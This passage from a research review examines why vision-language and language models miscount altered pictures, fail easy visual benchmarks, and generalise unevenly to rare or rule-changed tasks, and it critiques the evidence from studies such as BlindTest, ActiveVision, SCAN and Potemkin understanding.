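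Many of the models' other answers depended on what was in the picture. When Watanabe reversed the elements that cause an illusion, such as the direction of the arrowheads, Sonnet's answers usually reversed too. So a model may recognise a famous figure in one case and respond to its details in another.

### Whether the network encodes the right number

The counting errors have two main explanations. The network may not encode the picture well enough to count the parts, or it may encode the right number but give more weight to the usual one.

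To test this, Vo and colleagues trained probes on the internal signals of LLaVA-OneVision, a small VLM whose language model has half a billion parameters, to tell four-legged mammals from five-legged ones. They repeated the test with plain drawings of four or five rectangles, for which there is no usual number.

| Source of the answer | Mammals, correct (%) | Rectangles, correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
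| Probe on the vision encoder's output | 95.3 | 99.4 |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| The model's own answer | 49.7 | 65.5 |

The model answered "four" for 99.4% of the pictures of five-legged mammals, although a probe could usually distinguish them from pictures of four-legged ones, even at the last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detected.

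The mammal result may overstate how well the network encodes the number of legs. The image generator made five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so a probe could have learned to detect traces of editing. The rectangles avoid this problem, but they also weaken the conclusion, because the model was right about them only 65.5% of the time even though the probe at the last layer was always right. A network can therefore fail to use a number it encodes even when no familiar number could interfere.

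Alzahrani and colleagues studied attention, the mechanism that sets how much information a network draws from each part of its input. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to the parts to be counted was 35.2% higher for correct answers than for wrong ones, and in Gemma 3 4B it was 19.6% higher. This difference alone doesn't show that low attention caused the errors, because parts that are easy to see may both attract more attention and be easier to count.

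The researchers therefore artificially increased the models' attention to those parts, which produced the gain of 3.3 points in the table above. Because this adds nothing to the picture itself, they conclude that the models already had some of the information they needed. But the gain is about 18 of the 554 pictures, and the researchers chose the best of 12 settings for each model after seeing the results. Some settings also blocked attention to the rest of the picture, which removes context.

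Another experiment by Vo and colleagues suggests that some models could not count the legs accurately even when they largely stopped relying on the usual number. They showed o4-mini one normal and one five-legged animal as labelled examples, then told it that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. The share of answers giving the usual number fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3%.

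GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 9.5% to 60.8% with the same help. Some of that gain may come from copying the example, since three quarters of the test animals had five legs.

Both explanations therefore seem partly right. Expectation explains why the wrong answers are so often the usual number, but removing it does not make a model count well. The evidence that a network encodes the right number but does not use it in its answer is strongest for one small model, and the result for o4-mini suggests the opposite.

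### Comparison with people who only glance

People can make the same mistake when they don't look carefully. Ullman notes that someone who knows a famous illusion might mistake a look-alike for it at a glance, but would see the difference on a closer look. Vo and colleagues measured this by showing 78 people ten animals each, five of them altered, for between 0.2 and 2 seconds.

| Viewing time | Correct on altered animals (%) | Usual answer (%) |
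|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 50.0 | 34.4 |
| 0.5 seconds | 70.0 | 17.5 |
| 1 second | 82.9 | 14.3 |
| 2 seconds | 93.8 | 5.0 |

Even after seeing a picture for a fifth of a second, people did far better than the five models, which were right 2.1% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours people because they chose from a list of options and could learn during the session that some animals were altered.

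People scored 97.5% on the edited pictures in CounterCount, but this figure is also generous because it is based on the majority answer of 25 people per picture, all of whom had passed a screening test that included altered pictures. They knew what to expect, which may be why the explicit warning made no difference to them. The models still averaged only 53.8% with the warning, so the lack of one does not explain their low scores.

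Alzahrani and colleagues compare the models' behaviour to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which is fast, automatic thinking. The comparison describes the errors well, but the models have no time limit for processing a picture, and extended reasoning improved their counting much less than an extra second or two improved people's.

### Reasoning, cropping and pointing

On the pictures by Vo and colleagues, the later models GPT-5 and Grok-4, which use extended reasoning, averaged 30.7% and 17.7% accuracy. GPT-5 answered 84.7% of the chess and xiangqi questions correctly but only 4.8% of the animal ones. In three reasoning models, accuracy rose with longer reasoning up to a point, then fell. The models may have reasoned longest about the hardest pictures, so the fall does not prove that too much reasoning caused errors.

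The CounterCount scores are more relevant to models released in 2026, but the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna only with reasoning off, and both may do better in ordinary use. Batra (2025), in *Testing Gemini 3 Pro*, reports that in an informal test, this slightly older model correctly answered questions about four home-made drawings, including one of a cat with six legs. The drawings were crude, and the one of the cat contained the words "Count carefully!", so they are a much easier test than a realistic photograph.

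Cropping and zooming should help if a model overlooks small details. Vo and colleagues tested o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could run code to enlarge parts of a picture. It scored 25.1%, compared with 23.2% without these tools on pictures of the same size. It used the tools for only 29.7% of the questions, and its accuracy on those was 51.6%. The tools may not fully explain that higher accuracy, since the model decided when to use them and may have done so on easier pictures. On pictures of animals, only 8.3% of its answers were correct when it used the tools. o4-mini is a 2025 model, and newer ones may use such tools more often and more skilfully.

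Models trained to point at each item did much better on animals. Moondream-2B, which has only 2 billion parameters, marks the position of every item it finds, and the researchers took the number of marks as its answer. That answer was correct for 74.4% of the animals. Molmo-72B, which can choose whether to point, was correct 90.1% of the time when it pointed. But Moondream got none of the grid questions right. Telling ordinary models to locate each leg before counting raised their accuracy on animals by less than one percentage point.

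## Simple visual questions with no misleading expectation

A model that says a five-legged dog has four legs may be recalling the usual number, or it may have miscounted. Questions about plain shapes or invented scenes help separate these explanations, because they have no usual answer to recall and require almost no outside knowledge. If a model still gets them wrong, the problem must be in how it extracts information from the picture.

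### Overlapping circles and crossing lines

*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced BlindTest, the best-known early test of this kind. Its seven tasks use lines, simple shapes and letters, and include saying whether two circles overlap, how often two lines cross, or which letter of a word is circled in red. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58.07%, compared with 24% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 77.84%.

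The models could recognise the shapes and count them when they were well separated. Claude 3 Sonnet counted overlapping circles correctly 30% of the time and separate circles at least 96% of the time. All four models could read a word with a red circle on it, but they often named the letter next to the circled one.

A familiar answer did interfere in one task. Overlapping circles in two rows look like the Olympic rings, and when Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted six or more of them, it answered "five" 99.74% of the time. But the models also had trouble with overlapping pentagons, which resemble no famous logo, averaging only 31%.

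In at least two small open models, the vision encoder supplied the necessary information but the language model did not use it, as with the drawings of four or five rectangles. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the encoders' output, and these detected overlapping circles and counted line crossings with at least 99.47% accuracy. The full models were right about the circles 73% and 84% of the time, and about the crossings only 33% and 38% of the time. The comparison slightly favors the probes, because each learned a single task from thousands of examples, whereas a language model has to find the relevant detail for any question a user might ask.

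Later models do better on BlindTest. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 72.75%, compared with 58.48% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind*, a list of published scores, gives 61.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL in April 2026 and 40.3 for the slightly smaller Qwen2.5-VL. So a small open model may now match the average of the leading commercial models of 2024, although the scores may come from different versions of the test.

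### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's Humanity's First Exam, released in November 2026, covers a wider range of easy questions. Its 544 questions form 136 families of four, 79 with pictures and 57 with only text, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. Each family has an original question, called the seed, and three variants with the same logic but different wording, objects or layout. Models answered every question six times without web search or code. To pass a family under the strict measure, a model must answer each of the four questions correctly on four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

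The five best of the 18 models averaged 85.8% on this strict measure, compared with 96% to 98% on single tries. In *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, Faisal (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single tries and 92.4% on the strict measure. On the same measure, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

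If Astra's mistakes had been spread evenly and at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It actually did so 92.4% of the time, which means its mistakes were concentrated in a few families. It answered most of these easy questions correctly every time but repeatedly struggled with the equivalent of about ten families.

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of wrong answers to visual perception. Misjudging a position, direction or path accounted for 31% of all errors, and miscounting objects for 23%. Pictures appear in 58% of the questions, so many errors would involve them even if they were no harder than text, but models still made at least 1.9 times as many errors per picture question as per text question.

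Some questions in the test create misleading expectations. For example, thirteen of the text families contain instructions that require a model to suppress its natural response. The picture questions are better evidence than the text questions of how well a model sees.

### Whether the neon-sign question tests one ability

Kelly and colleagues required each seed to test a single ability, so that a failure would show which ability the model lacked. In one seed, which they class as colour identification, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, in order. The answer is green, yellow, white, blue, blue.

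To answer this, a model must separate the five words, find the third letter of each, identify that letter's colour, and list the colours in order. A model that identifies every colour correctly will still fail if it looks at the second letter of one word, and the circled-letter task showed that models can read a word and still be one letter off. Similarly, the question about mugs without steam belongs to the object-counting category, but a model also has to decide which mugs are at the front and which are steaming.

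A wrong list of colours therefore doesn't show which step failed. Researchers could find out by asking the model for the third letters alone, and then for the colour of a letter marked with an arrow. A wrong list is still good evidence of a failure to see, because every step depends on the picture and none requires knowledge about neon signs, but it is weaker evidence that the model has trouble with colours.

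### Pictures that require repeated looking

In July 2026, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *An Exam for Active Observers*, introduced a much harder test called ActiveVision. Its pictures contain too much detail to take in at a glance. There are 17 tasks, with five pictures each, and they fall into three groups:

- Scanning: finding and counting scattered items, such as separate areas of grassland in an aerial photograph.
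- Tracing: following a line, such as a tangled rope, and listing the labels along it.
- Comparing: matching fine details, such as finding the fabric patches with the same outline as a template.

A program first drew each picture with random shapes, positions and curves, so the researchers knew the exact answer. An image generator then turned the drawing into a realistic scene. The shapes have no names and the items follow no grid, so a short description of the picture can't contain the answer, and a solver has to keep looking back at the picture.

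Even at their highest reasoning settings, all six models solved few of the 85 items. GPT-5.5 solved nine (10.6%), Gemini 3.5 Flash seven, Gemini 3.1 Pro five, Claude Opus 4.7 four, Claude Fable 5 three (3.5%) and Claude Opus 4.8 two. Three people averaged 96.1% and took about 34 seconds per item. Their high scores also show that the image generator had rarely changed a picture enough to make its recorded answer wrong. The ranking of the models means little, since even the difference between nine items and three could be due to chance.

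The errors differed between the three groups of tasks. When counting, models missed a larger share of the items in more crowded pictures. When tracing, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. On the three tasks that required listing what a route passed, no model got a whole route right in any of 18 test runs.

When models compared pictures, they tended to report that nothing had changed. On two tasks that asked for the parts that differed, GPT-5.5 with medium or higher reasoning missed every real difference and never reported a false one. "No difference" is a default answer, but it does not come from a remembered fact about the picture.

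### Why the two tests give such different scores

Questions that are easy for people can vary greatly in difficulty for models. According to Faisal, the human raters for Humanity's First Exam averaged 90.8% on a single try, lower than the average of the three people who took ActiveVision. The best models scored above 96% on Humanity's First Exam, but no model scored above 11% on ActiveVision.

This is partly because the models tested on ActiveVision were older. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports significant progress on the easier test in the six months before its release. Humanity's First Exam also includes text questions, on which models make fewer errors.

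Strict scoring is another reason. An ActiveVision answer counts only if it is exactly right, and many items require handling a dozen or more details. A model that handled each of 15 details correctly 90% of the time, independently, would get the whole item right about 21% of the time. At 80% per detail, that falls to about 3.5%. Small lapses can therefore produce very low scores, but they don't explain why models lost their way at the start of a route.

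The selection of questions probably matters most. For Humanity's First Exam, Kelly and colleagues tried each candidate seed question four times on each of five models: Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They kept a seed only if at least one of these 20 tries failed. If all five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly, at least one of 20 independent tries would fail 46% of the time. Some seeds may therefore have passed the filter because of a rare chance mistake rather than because they were hard.

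The filter still makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions, because it removed every seed that all five models answered correctly on all four tries. Reviewers also kept only questions on which a leading model's failure would seem absurd. The average of 85.8% therefore probably understates how reliable the best models are on easy questions in general. The filter may also favour OpenAI's models slightly, since four of the five models used to find failures came from Google or Anthropic.

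Selection also affects the human figure. At least three of four raters had to answer each seed in the final test correctly, which excluded questions that many people get wrong. Even so, people might not do well on the strict measure. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. People's mistakes are probably not that random, but 85.8% should not be compared with an assumed human score of 100%.

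Zhang and colleagues designed all 17 tasks to be hard for anyone who looks only once, and gave each task equal weight. They did not select individual pictures based on whether models had failed on them. GPT-5.5's score of 10.6% measures how it handles such tasks, and does not mean it would fail nine out of ten ordinary questions about pictures.

### Why extra reasoning helps less with pictures

Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning improved performance far less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols. Similarly, on ActiveVision, raising GPT-5.5's reasoning from none to the highest setting increased the cost per item nearly a hundredfold, but the number of items solved rose only from two to nine. Claude Fable 5 did not improve when its cost per item was 31 times as high. In the 2024 test, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash trained to reason at length scored 71.59%,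 about one percentage point less than the ordinary version.

A plausible explanation is that written reasoning can use only what the model has already extracted from the picture. Written reasoning helped with two-hop questions and with the photograph of the glacier because the model could already find the intermediate item and only had to write it down. If a model misreads which way a rope turns, writing the mistake down adds no information that would correct it. The model can use the encoder's output again while it reasons, but the encoder normally processes the picture only once.

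Reasoning can strengthen a model's default answer. On the two ActiveVision tasks that required naming differences, GPT-5.5 without reasoning missed 73% of real differences and reported a difference in 21% of identical parts. With medium or higher reasoning, it reported no differences.

### Letting models write image-processing code

A model can also get information from a picture by running code. A program can separate an image into regions by colour and count them, or enlarge two outlines and measure how much they differ. Zhang and colleagues let three of the models write and run such programs in a coding environment and look at the results.

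| Model | Solved without tools (%) | Solved with code (%) | Tracing items solved with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.6 | 37.6 | 1 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.4 | 24.7 | 3 of 25 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 | 50.6 | 10 of 25 |

With tools, the models improved most on comparison items, where a program can crop and measure the shapes directly. GPT-5.5 solved only one of the 25 tracing items with tools, the same number as without them. None of the three models could count the closed loops in a tangle.

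Many of the remaining errors came from programs that misread realistic textures. GPT-5.5's program treated cracks between cobblestones as part of the pattern, and the model answered 12 instead of 10. In a picture of a hedge maze, a Claude model's program treated a shadowed hedge as an open path and drew a route straight through it. Checking the route also required seeing the picture correctly, and the model accepted it even though a person would have noticed the error at a glance.

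The tools were also slow. The models took an average of 12 to 15 minutes per item, about 25 times as long as a person.

### Misperception as an explanation for other failures

*Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found that many models give the same answer to a visual illusion even after a change to the picture reverses the correct answer. It suggests that such answers often come from memorised templates or expectations based on language. But GPT-5.5 also reported no change between pictures of newly invented shapes, which it could not have memorised. An unchanged answer alone is therefore weak evidence of memorisation. The errors on altered logos and animals are stronger evidence, because the wrong answers often matched the usual number.

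Misperception can also look like a failure to recall or combine facts. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that is shown Mukden Palace, in the Chinese city of Shenyang, and places it in Beijing. When asked whether the building is Mukden Palace, the model identifies it as the Forbidden City, so it has misidentified the building. Another model correctly confirms that an insect is a pale tussock moth but gives the wrong native region, so its error comes after recognition.

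The researchers turned this into a series of checks for four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. They counted a subject as recognised if the model answered yes to its name and no to three other names of the same type. If the model then answered the factual question wrongly, they repeated the question with the name included. A correct answer the second time suggests the model had learned the fact but could not use the picture to retrieve it, while another wrong answer suggests it had not learned it. All four models made both recognition errors and later errors.

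The recognition check is lenient because the question includes the name. A model might confirm that a moth is a pale tussock, and reject three other insects, without being able to identify it unaided. If it then failed the original question but answered correctly when given the name, the method would count this as a failure to recall a known fact, although the model might never have identified the moth. Some apparent failures to combine a picture with a fact may therefore be failures of recognition.

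In a small trial, the researchers used a model's internal signals to predict how it was likely to fail, then applied a matching remedy, such as repairing the image, helping with recognition or supplying the missing fact. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points.

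## Theories of what models represent and how they generalise

Late lookup, knowledge that a model has but doesn't apply, and memorised answers each explain some failures. Researchers have also proposed broader theories about what models learn in training and how far it carries over to new cases. Most of the evidence comes from older models, but the theories still make different predictions about which questions a model will get wrong.

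### New combinations of familiar parts

Anyone who understands "run", "jump" and "run twice" also understands "jump twice". In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human thought is systematic in this way, so people who understand one combination also understand others built from parts they know. They held that neural networks only learn associations, lack this ability, and are therefore poor models of the mind. Critics replied that people follow rules less strictly than this, or that better-designed networks can be more systematic.

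Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "jump left" becomes a left turn and a jump. Thirteen words produce 20,910 commands. After training on a random 80% of them, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. The researchers then trained networks on the full range of commands for "walk", "run" and "look", but on "jump" only by itself. The best of these networks got 1.2% of commands such as "jump twice" right.

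The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3% accuracy. The action of turning left also occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so the network had seen how it fits into longer sequences. Jumping occurred only in the answer to "jump" itself. When Lake and Baroni added eight combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks needed many similar examples to generalise, where a person would need only the rule. Oddly, one network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

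*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni themselves concede that a network trained on "jump" only in isolation may have no evidence that jumping is the same sort of thing as walking, which an English speaker already knows. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that a different type of network did better but also made unsystematic errors, so it had not fully learned any of the rules.

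The 2017 experiments used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformers behind today's language models. An ordinary transformer does no better on the "jump" test, with an error rate of 99.27%. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) therefore kept the transformer and changed its training. They trained a small network on 100,000 short lessons, each with its own invented language. Each lesson gave some instructions with their answers, then new instructions to carry out. Because the words changed meaning from lesson to lesson, the network could not rely on memorising them and had to work out each word from the examples and combine it with others.

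In the language they used for the final test, the answers are rows of coloured circles:

- "dax" is red, "wif" is green and "lug" is blue.
- "blicket" alternates the words on either side of it, so "wif blicket dax" is green, red, green.
- "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue, red.

To carry out "wif blicket dax kiki lug", a solver also needs to infer from the examples that "kiki" applies last. The part before "kiki" gives green, red, green, and the part after it gives blue. Swapping them gives blue, green, red, green.

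People who had studied 14 examples answered correctly 80.7% of the time, and the network 82.4%. The researchers had mixed human-like mistakes into the training answers at about the rate people make them, which makes the close match less impressive. When they took only the network's most probable answers, the most systematic version was right every time.

On SCAN, similar training cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99.27% to 0.22%. A standard network can therefore learn the skill that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it lacked, if its training rewards that skill. But the network failed completely on SCAN commands that required longer sequences of actions than it had practised, and on three kinds of new sentence structure in another test. Lake and Baroni conclude that this training does not prepare a network for kinds of lesson that the training did not cover.

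This account predicts that models will combine things well if they practised doing so in training. The experiments by Karmim and colleagues seem to contradict it, because practice with joined facts about some invented people did not help their networks join facts about others. But those networks had to recall both facts from training, whereas Lake and Baroni's network had all the examples it needed in its input. So did the networks in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, which learned to combine colours and animals in new ways after similar training. Practice in combining what is in the prompt may do little to help a model combine what it has stored.

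### Common and rare versions of a task

A second theory starts from models' initial training, in which they learn to predict likely text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicts that models will do worse when a task is rare in their training text, or when the right answer is an unlikely string of words, even if the task is no harder.

Their clearest example is the shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoding works the same way whatever the number, but three shifts are much more common online than the others. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and message boards use 13 by convention. When told the shift and shown an example, GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2.

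The wrong answers were often fluent. One sentence, encoded with a shift of 12, meant that something was not exactly planned from the beginning, but GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

Sorting tasks help separate the effect of a task's rarity from that of its difficulty. GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order with 80% accuracy and into reverse alphabetical order with 32%, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80%, so sorting backwards is evidently not a problem in itself. The likelihood of the answer also mattered, since GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

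Frequency does not predict every result. A cipher shift of 13 was by far the most common in the web text that McCoy and colleagues examined, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have contained a different mix of documents.

Reasoning models are a harder test for the theory, because their developers also train them to solve problems step by step. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1-preview five pairs of common and rare tasks and found that the gap in performance between them had almost disappeared. The gap returned when they made the tasks harder, for instance by using lists of words that all began with the letter i. On ciphers, accuracy still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

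The model was 100% accurate at forming words from the first letters of the items in a list and 99.9% accurate with the second letters, but it used far more reasoning tokens on the second task, which is rare. A rare task could therefore be harder for the model even when it was almost as accurate.

These results date from 2024, so they do not show how large the effect is in current models. A model that can run code may avoid the effect, since a program shifts letters by two places as easily as by three. The theory predicts where errors will occur but does not explain which internal process produces them.

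### Familiar methods under changed rules

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, looked for the same weakness by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One task was addition in base 9, which has no digit 9, so 10 follows 8. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in ordinary arithmetic but 100 in base 9. The last digits, 7 + 2, make nine, so the solver writes 0 and carries 1, and then 2 + 6 + 1 makes nine again. In other tasks, a programming language numbered the items in a list from 1 instead of 0, or a chess game began with the knights and bishops swapped.

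A model might fail such a task because it ignored the new rule, so the researchers also asked simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the changed tasks, even when it reasoned in writing. In arithmetic, some models' scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

Frequency again helps to explain the pattern. All four models tested did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but did not close it.

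Scores on most of the changed tasks were better than guessing, and models that did well on the ordinary version of a task generally did well on the changed one. Some of the skill therefore transferred, and Wu and colleagues do not conclude that the models only recite. GPT-4 appeared to combine recitation with transferable skill. As the numbers grew longer, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base 10 than in other bases, as one would expect if it was relying partly on memory in base 10.

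The changed tasks may also be slightly harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, but this difference seems too small to explain a fall in accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Someone who knows a tune in one key may have to recall it in that key before working out its notes in another, which could matter for the music task.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) raises a different objection, to the word "counterfactual". Answering what would have happened in a particular case often requires inferring a hidden circumstance from what did happen, which changing the base of a sum does not. In the paper's tests, based on school mathematics, GPT-4o scored 93.1% when it only had to apply a change and 68.6% when it also had to infer something hidden. The base-9 results are therefore evidence about applying a known method under a new rule, and they may understate how much trouble models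 had with full counterfactual questions.

### One concept or many copies

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training often produces what they call a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured if the network stores one concept as several disconnected pieces, each used in different contexts. A network that stored addition this way might add pencils more accurately than chickens. The representation is entangled if abilities that should be separate interfere with each other.

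Their main evidence comes from tiny networks that each draw one picture by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour. People bred these networks on a website called Picbreeder by choosing which pictures to vary further, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same structure in the usual way, starting from random values, to reproduce that skull, and the two pictures look identical.

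The networks differ internally. Because the input is only a position, the researchers could draw every neuron's response as a picture. Left-right symmetry appears early in the bred network, where both halves of the skull depend on the same components, but only in the final output of the trained network. Changing a single connection in the bred network could alter the width of the mouth or make one eye wink, while such changes in the trained network distorted the skull in meaningless ways.

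Two networks can give the same answers for every input and still store them very differently. Any resemblance between large language models and the network trained on the skull is conjecture. Each small network learned a single picture, so reusing anything would have helped it little, and Kumar and colleagues accept that a network trained on a vast number of skulls might learn symmetry on its own. The bred networks also had an unusual history, since people tend to pick symmetrical shapes early and build on them.

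For large models, the argument rests mostly on uneven behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three tries, but gave the wrong total all three times for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. It may have learned one general way of adding, or just more of the separate cases, and its answers are consistent with both. In March 2025, ChatGPT's image generator could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. This could reflect a fractured concept of adding a thumb, but a simpler explanation is that pictures of human hands are far more common.

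Studies of networks' internal steps provide evidence on both sides. Kumar and colleagues cite one in which a network trained on moves in the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules about particular squares. They also cite Lindsey and others (2025), who found that Claude added 36 and 59 partly by making a rough estimate.

But Lindsey and others also found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares some concepts between languages. When it was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, much the same internal features represented smallness and the idea of an opposite, and other features then selected a word in the right language. Replacing the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym" made the model give a synonym in all three languages, so it had been using the "opposite" features to answer. The model also reused parts of its addition method in other tasks. A feature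 for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was active in plain sums and when the model predicted a journal's year of publication from its volume number.

Some VLMs can name the broader category of a pictured robin even though they learned that category only from text, which is another sign of shared concepts. Large models evidently contain some widely reused concepts and some narrow rules, so the hypothesis is too strong if it means that ordinary training always splits concepts up. Researchers could still test it. If a model stores arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics, teaching it a better method in calculus problems should not improve its arithmetic in physics.

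### Explaining a concept without applying it

GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. When asked whether they rhymed, it correctly answered that they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) calls this pattern "Potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend.

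"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" argues that a short test can show whether a person understands a concept because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will get both the definition and the examples wrong. Let f*(x) be the correct verdict on whether x fits a concept, and f(x) the verdict of the person or model. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions that only a person with the correct understanding would get entirely right. A model has Potemkin understanding if f matches f* on every question in the keystone set but differs from it elsewhere. If models can have Potemkin understanding, a model that passes an exam designed for people may not understand the subject.

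The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, first asking for a definition of each. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The "Potemkin rate", which measures errors after a correct definition, was 0.55 for deciding whether something was an example and 0.40 for both producing and editing examples. Guessing would be right half the time on the first task, so the researchers doubled its error rate to make 1 equal to chance. A rate of 0.55 therefore means the models were wrong about 28% of the time.

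The study did not give people the same tasks, which is its biggest gap. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make such mistakes, but some of the questions look debatable, such as whether a Reddit post shows a particular psychological bias. Their definition also does not allow for slips. A poet who can define a sonnet may miscount the syllables in one line and still understand sonnets.

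Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models were at least consistent. They had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later judge it. The average score was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is chance. In a second test, models answered questions they had written themselves, sometimes with a deliberate mistake, and then graded the answers. The average was 0.62 on the same scale, so the grade differed from the expected one 31% of the time. The researchers call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also approve a wrong answer that it believes is right. But a model that tried to write a subtly wrong answer and accidentally wrote a correct one would also seem to have misunderstood.

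The two tests rank the models very differently. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.03 on the first and 0.66 on the second, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.61 and 0.36. The tests are therefore unlikely to measure the same underlying weakness.

Consistency may not be a good sign, because a model that has learned a concept wrongly can apply it wrongly every time. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that greater self-consistency was associated with greater vulnerability to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after accounting for benchmark scores.

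The idea is most useful as a prediction that a model's correct definition of a concept will be a poor guide to whether it can use that concept. Mancoridis and colleagues found some support for this when they made the keystone test stricter. Requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition only modestly improved their predictions of which models would answer ten further questions correctly.

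### When people make the same mistake

The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises, because many things that need water are not flowers. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on three kinds of logic task, including arguments of this form. People and models both answered more accurately when the content of a problem supported the correct inference.

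Whether such an error counts against a model depends on the claim at issue. Letting beliefs sway its logic does not by itself show that a model doesn't reason, because people make the same error. The error matters much more to someone who wants a model to check a legal argument, because they need to know whether the argument is valid, even if a human checker might have made the same mistake.

People and models can also make the same mistake for different reasons, and one way to check is to see what corrects it. Wu and colleagues accept that people might do worse in base 9 under time pressure but expect them to manage given enough time, though they did not test this. With the pictures of altered animals, a longer look did remove nearly all of people's errors. If extra time or reasoning corrects people but not a model, the similarity between their first answers is weak evidence about how either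 reached them.

Guessing how well people would do is also risky. Fodor and Pylyshyn's case relied on thought experiments about what any speaker would understand. When Lake and Baroni tested people on the invented language, participants got about a fifth of the instructions wrong, even though the examples stayed on the screen and the researchers had excluded anyone who wasn't paying attention. Many of the mistakes followed a pattern, such as turning every word into exactly one circle. A network that made the same mistakes would look unsystematic by Fodor and Pylyshyn's standard, even though it would be behaving much like the people in this experiment.

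McCoy and colleagues question whether people should be the standard. Tests written for people tend to reveal abilities that models share with people and miss weaknesses that only models have. For example, an examiner who had seen a student decode ciphers with shifts of 1 and 3 would have no reason to test a shift of 2.
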